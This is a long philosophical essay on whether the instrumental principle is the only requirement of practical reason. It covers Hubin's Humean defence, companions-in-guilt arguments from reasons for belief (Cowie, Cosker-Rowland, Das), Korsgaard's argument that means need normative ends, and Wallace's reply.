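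Hubin says that the charge of irrationality is "unshruggable" on the Humean view and on no other view he knows of. If a person's reasons come from her own ends, she can be unmoved by those reasons in only two ways. She might be unmoved by the ends themselves, which Hubin regards as a conceptual oddity, since to value something is to be in a state that typically motivates. Or she might be moved by her ends but not by the means to them, which is a failing on any theory that accepts pure instrumentalism. If her reasons come from anywhere else, she can also simply not care about the standpoint from which we are criticising her.

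He uses this to explain why many rationalists will be unhappy even if they win. They have already called the immoralist immoral, and she took no notice, so they want a stronger charge, irrationality. But this charge has force only because it appeals to things the accused cares about. If we build a concern for others into the definition of "rational", she can say that she doesn't care about being rational, and we are no better off. This is a strong objection to anyone who hopes to win over the immoralist by changing what the word means.

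Hubin's argument is weaker as a case against other requirements, and he doesn't claim that it settles the matter. It shows that criticism in terms of a person's own ends has a special grip on her, but whether a criticism grips someone is a separate question from whether it is correct. The man who distrusts weather forecasters can dismiss all our evidence that a gale is coming, and it will still arrive. Someone unmoved by her own values, or by the means to her ends, may likewise dismiss even the Humean's charge. Jollimore remarks, in a note about this part of the paper, that Hubin draws no sceptical conclusion about the force of the charge. Perhaps Hubin could have drawn one, since his later account does not claim that Humean reasons must impress anyone who asks why she should care.

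### Whether a shorter list deserves the benefit of the doubt

If neither Dreier nor Hubin shows that the instrumental principle is the only categorical requirement, a Humean may reply that she doesn't have to show it. Perhaps those who want to add requirements have to argue for them, and until they succeed we should accept only the instrumental principle. Robert Nozick, in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), gives the usual grounds for this. All theories of rationality have instrumental rationality in common, and it alone seems to need no justification, whereas any other theory has to give reasons for thinking that what it describes really is rationality. Hubin, who cites Nozick, adds that most anti-Humeans seem to accept the burden of proof.

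The rationalist and the instrumentalist both accept the instrumental principle, but they disagree about whether there is at least one further requirement that does not depend on desire. If shared ground needs no defence, then the instrumental principle needs none, but the instrumentalist's denial of any further requirement is not shared ground. Someone who accepts the principle and has no opinion about further requirements believes less than either of them, and if anybody occupies the default position, she does. Nozick himself describes instrumental rationality as the starting point, but treats it as an open question whether it is the whole of rationality.

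Thomas Schmidt argues for a general conclusion of this kind in *Instrumentalism about Practical Reason: Not by Default* (2016). He holds that rationalism isn't stronger than instrumentalism in any sense that would make instrumentalism the default. It isn't logically stronger, because neither P & Q nor P & ¬Q follows from the other. One might still think that rationalism is stronger because it demands more of people. It requires Ana to help the stranger as well as to take the means to her ends, while instrumentalism requires only that she take the means.

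But a theory can make fewer demands without making fewer claims. The instrumentalist says that Ana may walk past the stranger without going against reason if helping him serves none of her ends, and this claim can be mistaken just as the rationalist's can. When instrumentalism is combined with the view that reasons come from desires, it also makes demands that rationalists reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a madman who wants more than anything to start a nuclear war and knows he can do it by pressing a button. On a desire-based theory he ought to press it, whereas a theory that bases reasons on what is independently valuable presumably implies that he ought not to. Jollimore points out that the second kind of theory can still give desires some role. There might be things we have reason to pursue whether or not we want them, things we have no reason to pursue even if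 we do, and things worth pursuing only if we want them. A rationalist with a theory like this accepts some of the Humean's reasons and denies others, so she doesn't simply add to them.

Presumptions also need a purpose. Courts presume that the accused is innocent because it is worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. I can't see a similar case for presuming that Ana has no reason to stop. If we wrongly tell her that she has none, a man may spend the night in the road, which is worse than her missing her ferry because we made the opposite mistake. This doesn't show that we should presume that she has a reason, since how bad a mistake would be is not evidence about what reason requires. But it is hard to see what favours the shorter list apart from its simplicity.

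Simplicity has some weight, since we shouldn't believe in things for which we have no evidence. If someone told us that reason requires everyone to touch wood before a journey, we would be right to ask for an argument before believing it. That was Foot's complaint about silly rules, and it applies to each proposed requirement separately, including moral ones. But it doesn't follow that we should believe the instrumental principle is the only categorical requirement. A biologist who finds one species of blind fish in a cave has no grounds yet for saying that a second species lives there, or that none does. Simplicity would matter more if a second requirement had to be a new kind of thing, but a Humean who has accepted step 3 already admits that there are requirements whose authority doesn't come from any desire. Dreier could fairly reply that his explanation of M/E covers only M/E, so a moral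 requirement would still be a new kind of thing. But that reply relies on his explanation, and the presumption in favor of simplicity was supposed to help the Humean if the explanation failed.

If shorter lists of requirements deserve the benefit of the doubt, the empty list deserves it most. Hume, on Millgram's reading, and Finlay both accept the empty list, so the instrumentalist would have to argue for her one requirement before asking the rationalist to argue for a second. Nozick's claim that instrumental rationality needs no justification is meant to spare her this, but his claim works only if everyone accepts it, and Raz and Sylvan deny that there is any distinct instrumental requirement. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* also lists Williams and Aurel Kolnai as holding that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends, because working out the means is a matter of finding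 out what causes what.

It isn't even clear that a careful instrumentalist would end up with exactly one requirement. Someone who believes that she ought to see a doctor but refuses to intend to see one seems incoherent. So does someone who intends to spend Friday evening at home and also at the theatre, while believing that she can't do both. Neither need be neglecting the means to an end. Dreier's test seems to exclude the requirement of consistent intentions, since a person who made incompatible plans could still have reasons to do many things. It is less clear what the test implies about the requirement to intend what one believes one ought to do. If someone accepted every conclusion about what she ought to do but never acted on any of them, telling her that she ought to act on them would be as useless as giving Ann another desire. A Humean can reply that desires and beliefs about means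 normally move people without any such conclusion, so this second requirement is unnecessary. Even if that is right, the Humean is now choosing between accounts of how people act for reasons, and no presumption can settle that choice. Neither addition would help the rationalist establish moral requirements, since both concern only how a person's attitudes fit together.

An instrumentalist can give a positive account of rationality instead of presuming that instrumentalism is true until somebody refutes it. Fehige does this in *Instrumentalism* (2001), which defines the doctrine as the claim that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends can't. He proposes that acting rationally is, in essence, looking after the things dear to our hearts as best we can, and that we should be as instrumentalist as this proposal turns out to be. Roughly, something is dear to a person if thinking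 of it fully and vividly would please her. A plumber concentrating on a dripping tap isn't thinking of his children, but they are still dear to him, because the thought of their happiness would please him if he turned his mind to it.

On this account, Ana has a reason to stop if clearly picturing the man's rescue would please her, or if picturing him lying there until morning would distress her, whatever she happens to be thinking about as she hurries past. Either reaction would mean that she cares about his rescue. If neither thought would affect her, she has no such reason on Fehige's proposal. The list is so short, on his view, because reason's only task is to look after what we care about. The rationalist will answer that this is the point in dispute. She can agree that looking after what we care about is part of being rational but deny that it is the whole of it. Fehige then has to show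 that his account explains our judgments about reasons better than hers does, and he has to show this for people like Ana, whose indifference to the stranger is what the two sides disagree about.

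## Whether being undeniable makes the principle a poor comparison

Dreier defended the instrumental principle by arguing that nobody could act for reasons without it. If he is right, the principle is very hard to deny, which is partly why rationalists chose it as a companion for morality. But moral requirements may lack whatever makes the principle hard to deny, and then a Humean could accept the principle and still reject them. Christopher Cowie has turned this suspicion into a general objection to companions-in-guilt arguments, which he developed in a debate about reasons for belief, the most popular companion in recent work.

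### The argument from reasons for belief

In an example of Cowie's, a traveller reads on a departure board that his train leaves at 8:25. He seems to have a reason to believe this, whether or not he wants to. Terence Cuneo, in a 2007 book, and several other philosophers use such reasons against moral error theorists, who argue that moral claims are false because they imply categorical reasons and there are none.

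1. If being categorical is enough to show that there are no moral reasons, it is also enough to show that there are no reasons for belief.
2. There are reasons for belief.
3. So being categorical is not enough to show that there are no moral reasons.

One might object to the first, the parity premise, that reasons for belief do depend on desire, because people want their beliefs to be true. Siegel, in *On Herbert J. Phillips, "Why Be Rational?"*, cites a counterexample by Thomas Kelly. Someone who hasn't yet seen a popular film wants to have no beliefs about how it ends. If a reliable friend lets the ending slip, she has a reason to believe the friend, although doing so frustrates her only goal in the matter.

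Siegel credits Herbert Phillips with an early version of the argument, published in 1940, which also involved means and ends. Phillips imagines a man who goes to the dentist without wanting to. He thinks that merely understanding that he must go to be healthy could not move the man, and concludes that a categorical fact about what he ought to do must move him. Phillips was not satisfied with the obvious Humean explanation, that the man wants to be healthy and believes that the dentist will help, but nothing in the example rules it out.

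This companion looks strongest on the second premise. According to Cuneo, someone who denies that there are reasons for belief must accept that there is no reason to believe her own view, that no belief is justified or rational, and that there are no valid arguments for anything. Rach Cosker-Rowland added that knowledge requires justification, so if there were no reasons for belief, nobody would know anything, not even that someone is having a thought right now.

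### Cowie's objection and Cosker-Rowland's reply

Cowie (2014), in *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work*, grants that reasons for belief exist and that they share every feature error theorists object to in moral reasons. He considers two possible grounds for accepting reasons for belief. The first is that denying them is self-defeating. This would justify accepting them despite their being categorical, but it would not justify accepting moral reasons, because there could be an excellent reason to believe that there are no moral reasons. The second is that it is clearly false that no belief is ever justified. But it is also clearly false that there is nothing wrong with torturing babies for fun, and if such judgments count as evidence, we can use this one against the error theorist directly, which makes the comparison with belief redundant. Cowie thinks that every companions-in-guilt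 argument of this kind faces one of these two problems.

He compares the first problem with a debate about numbers. W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that even philosophers who are wary of abstract objects should believe in the mathematical objects that science can't do without. They didn't conclude that abstract objects are unproblematic, and they still didn't accept the parts of mathematics that science doesn't need. The man with the food stall would be in a similar position if the council renewed the pub's licence only because the pub is the town's storm shelter. The council could still count noise against his stall, because the town doesn't need the stall for shelter.

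Cosker-Rowland (2016), in *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments*, replies that reasons for belief and moral reasons are the same relation between different things. Dinosaur bones count in favour of a belief about the past, and the fact that a woman is drowning counts in favour of saving her. If "reason" were ambiguous, as "bank" is between rivers and money, we shouldn't be able to use the word once for both, but we can say that her drowning is a reason to believe that she needs help and to save her. Someone who accepts reasons for belief therefore accepts the relation, and moral reasons are only more instances of it. The remaining objection is that we should posit as few things as possible, even of a kind we already accept, but Cosker-Rowland thinks this is too weak to justify concluding that most of our moral talk is mistaken.

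Cosker-Rowland illustrates the point with a parent who returns from a Pacific island to find that his young daughter can answer any question he asks about it, and who knows that nothing explains this. He should still doubt fortune-tellers, but he shouldn't expect her to get the next question about the island wrong. On this view, the analogy with numbers fails because Quine and Putnam believed only in what science needs, and so had reason to doubt anything it didn't need, whereas nobody thinks that the only things that exist are those it would be self-defeating to deny.

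This is a good answer to anyone who finds the relation of counting in favour too strange to believe in. It doesn't show that moral considerations stand in that relation. People who accept that the moon causes tides can't object to causation as such, but that gives them no reason to think that the moon causes happy marriages. Likewise, a Humean can accept that evidence counts in favour of beliefs and still doubt that a stranger's injury counts in favour of Ana's stopping if she doesn't care about him.

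### Cowie's second version and the replies to it

Cowie's second paper, *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2016), responds to critics who said that by granting categorical reasons for belief he had granted all that the strategy needs. This time he doesn't grant them. An error theorist who has already denied that torture is wrong will agree that the board is evidence, since it makes an 8:25 departure more probable, but will readily deny that it gives the traveller a categorical reason to believe anything. Cuneo's side can rule this out only by claiming that being evidence and being a reason for belief are the same thing. But then reasons for belief are just facts about probability, which are categorical without being mysterious. Moral reasons would still be mysterious, because the most plausible way to reduce reasons for action to ordinary facts is to say that the action serves a desire,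 and categorical reasons by definition don't depend on desires.

Cowie thinks they are different. Suppose someone has evidence about how many passengers wore hats on last Tuesday's ferry, but doesn't care about the matter and would have no use for a true belief about it. Her evidence bears on the number of hats, but Cowie doesn't see why it should count in favour of forming a belief. He extends Foot's point about the rude guest to belief, suggesting that reasons to believe, like those of etiquette or the law, have force only for someone who has a reason to take part.

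Das (2017), in *Bad News for Moral Error Theorists*, answers that Cowie has found no incoherence in the strategy. Both sides can agree that there are reasons for belief of some sort. They disagree about whether these reasons are categorical in the strong sense that error theorists attribute to moral reasons. The error theorists Richard Joyce and Jonas Olson have criticised Finlay's view that moral reasons are relative to some end or standard. Das argues that the error theorists' case for treating moral reasons as strongly categorical applies equally well to reasons for belief. Murphy (2020), in *Why Epistemic Reductionism Won't Save the Moral Error Theorist*, extends this argument and concludes that error theorists can't adopt a reductive account of reasons for belief while treating moral reasons as irreducible.

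These replies work best against error theorists, whose view depends on a particular account of what moral claims mean. Finlay would treat both kinds of reason as relative to ends, and a Humean who follows him needn't say that moral claims are false.

Campbell (2017) argues in *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox* that nobody can coherently deny that there are irreducible categorical reasons for belief. Moore's paradox is that it is absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it". It sounds just as absurd to say "I have evidence that it's raining, but no reason to believe it". But Moore's sentence can be true, because it can rain when the speaker doesn't believe it. So the absurdity of the second sentence doesn't by itself show that it is false.

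*What's Left for the Companions in Guilt Argument?* treats the "bullet-biting response" as crucial to recent attacks on the strategy, and considers five objections to it, of which only the last seems to be a serious threat. Others have looked for a better companion. Cowie's *Companions in guilt arguments* (2018) surveys arguments that use mathematics and prudence (what is good or bad for a person) as well as belief. According to a review of the collection *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics*, Guy Fletcher thinks that we can plausibly explain reasons for belief in terms of truth, but that nothing similar works for prudence. That would make prudence more like morality, but prudence is also easier to reject than reasons for belief. Wouter Kalf replies that prudence is reducible if belief is, and that error theorists could reject prudence too in any case.

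### The same dilemma for the instrumental principle

Cowie says his 2014 argument applies whatever the companion is. Suppose a rationalist tells Humeans to accept the instrumental principle because nobody could act for reasons without it. People could act for reasons without a requirement to help strangers, so a Humean can accept the principle on this ground without conceding anything about morality. If the principle is instead secure because it is merely formal, the comparison fails again, since a requirement to stop for an injured man isn't merely formal. Or the rationalist may point to Ana in her chair and say anyone can see that something is wrong. But the rationalist could say the same of Ana walking past the injured man, and then wouldn't need the ferry example.

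The 2016 version also applies here. Just as the error theorist agrees that the board is evidence, a Humean can agree that Ana must leave by nine to catch the ferry, but deny that there is any further requirement. On Hubin's account, for example, there is only a relation between her leaving and her end. But the rationalist has a better answer here than in the case of belief, because that relation doesn't explain what Ana does wrong by staying in her chair.

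How much the dilemma matters depends on what the Humean originally claimed. If she claimed that no requirement could have authority that doesn't come from a desire, it doesn't matter that the counterexample is a special case. Someone who says that no mammal lays eggs can't save the claim by pointing out that the platypus is unusual in other ways. The companion needs to share only the feature the Humean objected to. Cowie's first version helps a Humean who makes the weaker claim that such authority is suspect, and that we should accept it only where we have a special reason to.

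Cosker-Rowland says in a note that error theorists have given us no reason to accept a presumption of this sort. The presumption may seem attractive, Cosker-Rowland suggests, because it is easily confused with the claim that if there are no categorical reasons, we should doubt any particular one. This seems right. A Humean can still say that authority of this kind always needs an explanation, and that she has one for the instrumental principle but not for morality. But she is then asking for a positive argument for moral requirements, and a rationalist who draws only the modest conclusion admits to still needing one.

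The comparison is not always redundant either. The evidence for morality may be enough to answer the error theorist only once something else has disposed of her objection, whereas Cowie assumes that it is either enough by itself or no help. Suppose a sailor reports a light on a coast where, according to the harbour master, no lamp could stay lit. The sailor's word may not be enough to overturn the harbour master's opinion. If a survey ship then photographs a lamp burning further along the same coast, the photograph doesn't show that the sailor saw a light, but it removes our reason for dismissing his report. Similarly, someone may be fairly sure that Ana ought to stop for the man but distrust their own judgment because they have read Mackie. The instrumental principle could remove that distrust even if it has little else in common with morality.

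The dilemma does more damage to the conclusion that we must accept both instrumental and categorical requirements or neither. That conclusion requires the two kinds to be on a par in everything that bears on whether to accept them, including the evidence for each. If nobody could act for reasons without the instrumental principle, the two kinds are not on a par.

This objection doesn't affect rationalists who think the principle presupposes other requirements. Lillehammer (2019), in *Companions in guilt*, distinguishes arguments by analogy from arguments by entailment, in which the companion could not be true unless some ethical claim were true. Fletcher (2009), in *Uneasy Companions*, reports that Lillehammer counts Hampton and Korsgaard's argument as one by entailment, though Hampton's remark about "mysterious objectivity" reads more like an analogy. Cowie directs his dilemma only at arguments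 by analogy. In an argument by entailment, it doesn't matter how different the companion is from morality.

### Choosing between the two companions

Reasons for belief are the safer comparison to use against someone like Mackie, who objects to anything that directs people regardless of what they want. These reasons resemble moral reasons in ways that the instrumental principle doesn't. The person avoiding the end of the film has a reason for belief that goes against everything she wants in the matter. Reasons for belief also support something specific, whereas the husband can always satisfy the instrumental principle by giving up the ring. The traveller can't escape the evidence about the 8:25 by changing his plans.

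Categorical reasons for belief are also harder to give up than the instrumental principle. A Humean who gives up the instrumental principle, as Finlay does, keeps the everyday "oughts" that depend on people's ends. She has to say something awkward about Ana, but her case for Humeanism is unaffected. If she gives up categorical reasons for belief, she has to admit that her arguments give people no reason to accept Humeanism unless believing it would serve their aims. She can answer that Humeanism may still be true, and that people who want the truth have a hypothetical reason to follow the evidence. This is consistent, but it is a lot to accept just to avoid saying that Ana ought to help a stranger.

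Reasons for belief have a serious drawback against Humeans in general, though, because a Humean may not need to give them up. She claims that all reasons for *action* depend on desires or values, and a reason to believe that a train leaves at 8:25 does not contradict this. If she agrees with Williams that reasons for action must be able to move the agent, she can point out, as Cowie does, that on the standard view people need a desire to act but not to form a belief. But the instrumental principle concerns what people intend and do, so if it has authority that does not come from a desire, her theory is false.

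A rationalist can use the two companions in turn. If the Humean says that authority independent of desire makes no sense, the rationalist can point to the departure board. If the Humean replies that it makes sense for belief but not for action, the rationalist can point to Ana in her chair. The Humean may still deny, as Finlay does, that Ana violates any requirement. But a Humean who accepts such authority for belief can no longer reject it for action on the ground that it is unintelligible in general, and needs an argument about action in particular.

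## Korsgaard's argument that the instrumental principle cannot stand alone

Cowie's dilemma does not threaten a philosopher who can show that the instrumental principle would be false unless some further requirement were true. Christine Korsgaard tries to show this in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997. Most philosophers think it obvious that practical reason requires people to take the means to their ends, and argue only about whether it requires anything more. Korsgaard asks why it requires even that, and concludes that it cannot do so unless it also requires people to have certain ends. If she is right, instrumentalism is incoherent, whatever the truth about morality.

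*The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* quotes a sentence in which Korsgaard gives three versions of the claim, each weaker than the last. She says that hypothetical imperatives cannot exist without categorical ones, or at least without principles directing us to certain ends, or at least without something that gives our ends "normative status" (roughly, makes them worth pursuing). The differences matter because only a categorical imperative would give rationalists the second requirement they want. A Humean might agree that something gives ends their status, and say that it is the agent's own values.

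### Why means need something from ends

Korsgaard distinguishes two versions of the instrumental principle. On the first, Ana has a reason to leave by nine if she has a reason to catch the ferry. On the second, she has a reason to leave by nine if she is going to pursue catching the ferry. Korsgaard objects that the second version derives a reason from a mere fact about what someone is going to do. The first version avoids this problem, but it gives Ana no reason to leave by nine until she has a reason to catch the ferry. She may have one because she has to open her shop in the morning, but then she needs a reason to open the shop. A principle about means can pass reasons along this chain but cannot supply the first one. Korsgaard infers that someone who thinks the instrumental principle is the only principle of reason cannot also think that wanting something is a reason to pursue it.

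Hubin presents Korsgaard's case against the Humean as one dilemma inside another. If the Humean cannot distinguish a person's ends from what she actually does, then Ana's staying in her chair shows that staying was her end, and she has taken effective means to it. In that case nobody could break the instrumental principle, and Korsgaard, like Finlay, thinks that a principle nobody could break cannot guide anyone.

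If the Humean does distinguish them, Korsgaard sees two ways to do it. He can say that Ana's ends are the things she has reason to want, but then reason governs ends as well as means. Or he can say that her ends are what she "really wants", as opposed to what she thinks she wants or wants just at the moment. Then he must add that she ought to pursue what she really wants even when something else tempts her, and Korsgaard thinks that this too is a requirement beyond the instrumental principle.

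### Why choices alone do not reveal ends

Korsgaard thinks that Hume could not distinguish ends from conduct. Hubin doubts this but grants it for the sake of argument, and looks at a modern theory that has the same problem. According to the doctrine of revealed preference, which some economists and decision theorists have held, a person's preferences consist in her choices or her dispositions to choose. Write A ≻ B for "she prefers A to B". Then

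A ≻ B if and only if she takes A when she can have A or B but not both

A theorist who observes enough of an agent's choices can assign a number, called a utility, to each outcome, and advise her to choose the option with the highest expected utility. But if her preferences consist in her choices, advising her to choose what she prefers amounts to advising her to choose whatever she chooses.

The economist Amartya Sen allowed one exception, for people whose choices are inconsistent. The usual example is someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she starts with C, she will pay a dollar to exchange it for B, another to exchange B for A, and a third to exchange A for C. She then has C again and three dollars less. Philosophers call such a person a money pump and usually regard her as irrational.

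Hubin argues that choices alone don't show even this. He imagines a spa with a Jacuzzi, a sauna and a swimming pool, where it costs a dollar to enter any room. Arnold, tired after work, pays a dollar to sit in the Jacuzzi, another to move to the sauna, another to swim, and then, tired from swimming, another to get back into the Jacuzzi. After first getting in, he has paid three dollars to return to where he started, but nobody thinks that he has done anything foolish.

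An observer who records only rooms and dollars cannot tell Arnold from the victim of a money pump. The woman with circular preferences may want to own each of the three things for a short time, as Arnold wants to spend a little time in each room. We call her irrational because we assume she doesn't want that, but this is an assumption about her ends, which the observer was supposed to learn from her choices.

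If preferences are defined by choices, people cannot fail to maximize their utility, even by being inconsistent. Hubin blames this definition, which he thinks has little to recommend it anyway, since it doesn't let us predict anything without further assumptions about what people care about. A Humean can say that choices are often the best evidence of what someone wants without saying that wanting consists in choosing. This answers the charge that Humeans must make the instrumental principle impossible to violate, but they still have the harder task of saying what ends are.

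### Amelia's conduct, pursuits and ends

Hubin answers with the example of Amelia and her overbearing mother. When they talk, Amelia repeatedly and predictably says things that start quarrels. She says them intentionally, but she isn't trying to start a quarrel and would much rather avoid one. Her conduct therefore goes against her ends, and a Humean can tell her that she has a reason not to say such things.

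Suppose Amelia learns to do so because she hopes that if she is agreeable for long enough, her mother will become less overbearing and they will have a healthier relationship, which is what she wants most. But her mother will change only if Amelia stands up to her. Amelia now pursues harmony, but her end is a healthy relationship, and pursuing harmony doesn't serve that end. Hubin says it is rationally advisable for her to stand up for herself. She need not be irrational if she had no way of knowing that this would work. But when she asks a friend for advice, she wants to hear what will work, not what would be reasonable to try given her evidence.

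On this account, a person's ultimate ends are the things she values for their own sake. Hubin can therefore criticize what people do and what they pursue, and he can criticize an end for getting in the way of other ends, but he can't call an ultimate end irrational in itself. Humeans have always denied that anyone can, so he thinks a critic who demands such criticism is asking them to give up their theory.

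This is a good answer to the charge that Humean advice could never go against what people do. But Amelia is not an ideal example of someone who breaks the instrumental principle. When she pursues harmony, she takes the means she believes will work, just as Ana does when she leaves at nine for a ferry that has already sailed. When she starts a quarrel, she may not realise in time what effect her remark will have. To defend both good advice and the instrumental principle, Hubin needs to explain what goes wrong when someone knows what her end requires and does not intend to do it.

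### Where the reasons for ends come from

Korsgaard's remaining complaint is that a Humean who appeals to real wants has added a requirement to pursue them. This puzzles Hubin at first, since the claim that people ought to pursue what they really want is already the Humean theory. He quotes David Lewis's remark, from another debate, that "what is already there cannot be added". But he thinks there is a better objection behind the complaint, which doesn't depend on whether people can violate the instrumental principle. Humeans believe both that reasons pass from ends to means and that reasons begin with the agent's desires or values. Few people dispute the first belief, but the second is not about means.

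Hubin states the difficulty as three claims that a Humean might be tempted to accept together:

(a) Practical reason endorses things only because they serve an agent's ends.

(b) Ends cannot pass on reasons unless there are reasons for the ends.

(c) Reason cannot judge ultimate ends in themselves.

If all three are true, practical reason never endorses anything. Suppose Ana's ultimate end is to see her garden every morning. By (c), there is no reason for that end, so by (b) it can't give her a reason to catch the ferry, and by (a) nothing else can. The Humean could avoid this by saying that reason endorses whatever ends people have. But then he has to defend the principle that people ought to bring about their ends, and he can't defend it as advice about means.

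Quinn's example of a man disposed to turn on radios shows why it is hard to solve the problem by describing desires more fully. Someone who accepts (b) will treat the man's warm feelings and regrets as further facts about him and still ask for a reason.

### Kelsen and Hart

Hubin rejects (b), and he compares reasons with laws to explain how he can. Legal positivists hold that law is entirely a human product, whereas natural-law theorists hold that human rules are valid law only if they conform to a standard that exists independently of us. For a positivist, a parking rule may be valid because a town council made it under a statute, and the statute valid because a parliament passed it under a constitution. Since this chain cannot go on forever, it must end in a most basic norm, which raises the question of what makes that norm valid.

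Hans Kelsen, a legal positivist, called the basic norm of a legal system the *Grundnorm*, and held that it exists because people in fact obey it. But he didn't think that a norm's existing made it valid, and no more basic law could make the *Grundnorm* valid, so he concluded that we presuppose its validity. Hubin thinks this is no answer, and compares it, in Bertrand Russell's phrase, to "theft over honest toil". He argues that if validity could have a source outside the chain of laws, it need not belong only to the basic norm that people happen to obey. It could as easily belong directly to particular statutes, or to a morally better basic norm that nobody follows.

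Hart holds that Kelsen's question rests on a mistake, because the basic rule defines what "valid" means within a legal system and so is itself neither valid nor invalid. According to Hubin, Kelsen was still looking for a kind of validity that laws could have from outside every legal system, which a positivist should have stopped looking for.

On Hubin's view, Korsgaard and Quinn make the same mistake about ends. Ana's ultimate ends set the test of what is rationally advisable for her, so they can make other things advisable without being advisable themselves. The Humean therefore doesn't need to add a principle that people ought to bring about their ends. If someone asks why Ana's ends should make anything advisable for her, the Humean can answer that this is what he meant by "advisable".

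Hubin admits that the comparison is imperfect. People use "valid" almost entirely within systems of rules, but they use "reason" in many ways and disagree about what it means. He claims only that when we ask about someone's reasons, one thing we want to know is how an action looks from within her own values. Korsgaard can agree that we sometimes want to know this and reply that she was asking something else.

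### The price of Hubin's answer

A positivist can tell a man that he has a legal reason to do something, and the man can agree yet correctly think that reason completely unimportant in deciding what to do. Hubin thinks this is an objection only to people who combine the positivists' account of what makes laws valid with the natural-law theorists' idea of how much validity matters. He thinks Humeans have to lower their expectations in the same way. When we tell Ana that leaving by nine is rationally advisable, we are only giving her advice from the standpoint of her own ends.

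Hubin adds that people can advise one another from many standpoints. The Humean should accept this and deny only that advice from the other standpoints concerns what is rationally advisable. This considerably weakens her original objection to morality. She wanted to say that Ana has no reason to stop for the injured man if she doesn't care about him. On Hubin's account, she is saying that stopping would not serve anything Ana values. A rationalist can agree with that and still say that Ana ought to stop.

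The Humean can reply that advice based on Ana's own values has a special connection with her, since it appeals to things that already move her. Hubin argued for this view in his 1999 paper. But the reply concerns which advice Ana is likely to listen to, and the rationalist does not claim that she would listen.

### Willing as making a law for oneself

Korsgaard has her own explanation of where the reasons for our ends come from. On her view, to will an end, as opposed to wishing for it, is to set oneself to be its cause, and therefore to set oneself to use the available means. People can do this because they can reflect on their desires. In a passage that *Kantians Desire* quotes, she describes having a powerful impulse to act, then "backing up" from it and asking whether to act. Her answer is that a reflective mind cannot settle this by pointing to the desire and needs a reason. (According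 to *Kantians Desire*, many philosophers who otherwise sympathize with her dislike this picture of stepping back from one's own mind.)

Korsgaard argues that a reason for pursuing an end has to last when desires change. Suppose that Ana decides at eight to catch the ferry, but by nine she is enjoying the conversation and would rather stay. If her end were whatever she wanted most at any moment, then at nine her end would be to stay, and she would not have failed at anything by missing the ferry. She can have failed only if her decision at eight still has some claim on her at nine. Korsgaard says that to stay committed to an end in the face of distracting desires, I need "something to say to myself" about why I am doing it, something better than the fact that I wanted it yesterday. So in making her decision, Ana must have treated it as settling what she would have reason to do later. She made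 a law for herself, and Korsgaard thinks that willing an end in this way "in a sense makes it good".

Korsgaard considers a "heroic existentialist", who chooses an end without supposing that anything is good about it apart from his choice. She argues that even he must take his own act of will to give him a reason. The instrumental principle therefore depends on our power to make laws for ourselves, and Korsgaard traces morality to the same power. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* cites a 2009 work of hers for the view that the principle is only an aspect of a categorical requirement.

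The existentialist is a problem for the stronger versions of Korsgaard's claim. No principle directed him to his end, and if he had chosen something else, he would have had just as much reason to take the means to that. If his choice is enough to give his end its status, then he ought to take the means even though reason does not require him to have this end or any other. So the example supports only the weakest version, that something must give ends their status. The stronger versions need a separate argument that a person's choices can give ends this status only if those choices conform to some further law, such as the moral law.

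Her account also risks the problem she found in Hume. If willing an end includes willing the means, someone who doesn't will the means seems to have stopped willing the end, not broken the principle. Korsgaard herself writes, in a passage quoted in *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives* (Kong 2012), that whoever does not follow the principle is "not willing the end at all". Finlay raised a similar problem for her roller-coaster rider. Perhaps she can answer that willing takes time and that people can do it badly. Someone who drops a stitch is still knitting, and Ana may be willing the end of catching the ferry over the course of the evening even though she lapses at nine. This seems the best way to understand the idea that she has made a law, since people can break laws that still apply to them.

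### Wallace on ends that people do not endorse

Wallace agrees with Korsgaard that people can commit themselves to ends, and that this is more than having a desire. But he denies that they must think they have a reason to pursue those ends. In his example, someone in a spiteful mood resolves to burn all his roommate's books without believing that this is good or justified in any way.

Korsgaard argues that a choice belongs to the agent, rather than just happening in him, only if he could fail to carry it out, and that the possibility of failure depends on a general principle about what he has reason to do. Wallace replies that a plan is enough to make failure possible. If a man plans to burn all his books but forgets the cookbooks in the kitchen, he has failed, whatever he thinks about reasons. Moreover, if choosing to do something involved accepting that one ought to do it, nobody could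 choose to do what he thinks he ought not to do, but people often seem to make such choices.

Wallace then asks what the man could say to himself as he carries the books out to the fire. He could say that he has resolved to do this. That is a better answer than that he wanted to do it yesterday, but he needn't think it justifies him. Wallace thinks Korsgaard assumes that either our desires fix our ends or we endorse our ends, and so overlooks the possibility that we commit to an end without endorsing it.

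Wallace concedes that long-term plans are different. If I believe that I ought to spend next Saturday in the office reading admissions files, it would be odd to say that I intend to stay at home and watch the game. I would be hoping not to act on my intention, and I could hardly base other plans on it. Over shorter periods, though, people often continue out of what he calls "volitional inertia", as when someone keeps changing television channels long after it is clear that there is nothing to watch. Even the book-burner would probably stop if a football game caught his interest, because his anger would have faded by then.

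Short-term cases are enough to raise a problem for Korsgaard's argument. Suppose the man intends to burn the books, knows he will need matches, and doesn't intend to get any. He seems to be in the same position as Ana in her chair, though he never thought his end was worth pursuing. If so, the instrumental principle applies even to people who give their ends no normative status.

Wallace also offers his own explanation of why the principle binds people, which doesn't involve any principle about ends. He thinks that nobody can intend to do something without believing that it is possible. Since Ana intends to catch the ferry, and knows the timetable and her own mind, she believes three things at nine o'clock:

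1. It is possible that I will catch the ferry.
2. That is possible only if I intend to leave now.
3. I do not intend to leave now.

These beliefs can't all be true. She can make them coherent by intending to leave or by giving up the ferry, the two options the instrumental principle allows her. On this account, the principle gets its force from the requirement to have coherent beliefs.

John Broome and another reader of the paper objected that Ana might instead come to believe, falsely, that she intends to leave. Her beliefs would then be coherent, but she would still be violating the instrumental principle. Wallace answers that people can ordinarily tell what they intend if they reflect for a moment, so it would be irrational for Ana to be wrong about this. That may be enough to save his explanation, but it oddly makes Ana's mistake fundamentally one in her beliefs, when it seems to concern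 what she is doing about the ferry.

Wallace's explanation covers only means the agent believes to be necessary. If someone has to write a conference paper by the summer, it might be sensible to begin tomorrow, though she could begin next week. Wallace thinks this wider kind of good planning probably does apply only to ends that people endorse. Korsgaard may therefore be right about much of what we call instrumental rationality, even if she is wrong about the principle she discussed.

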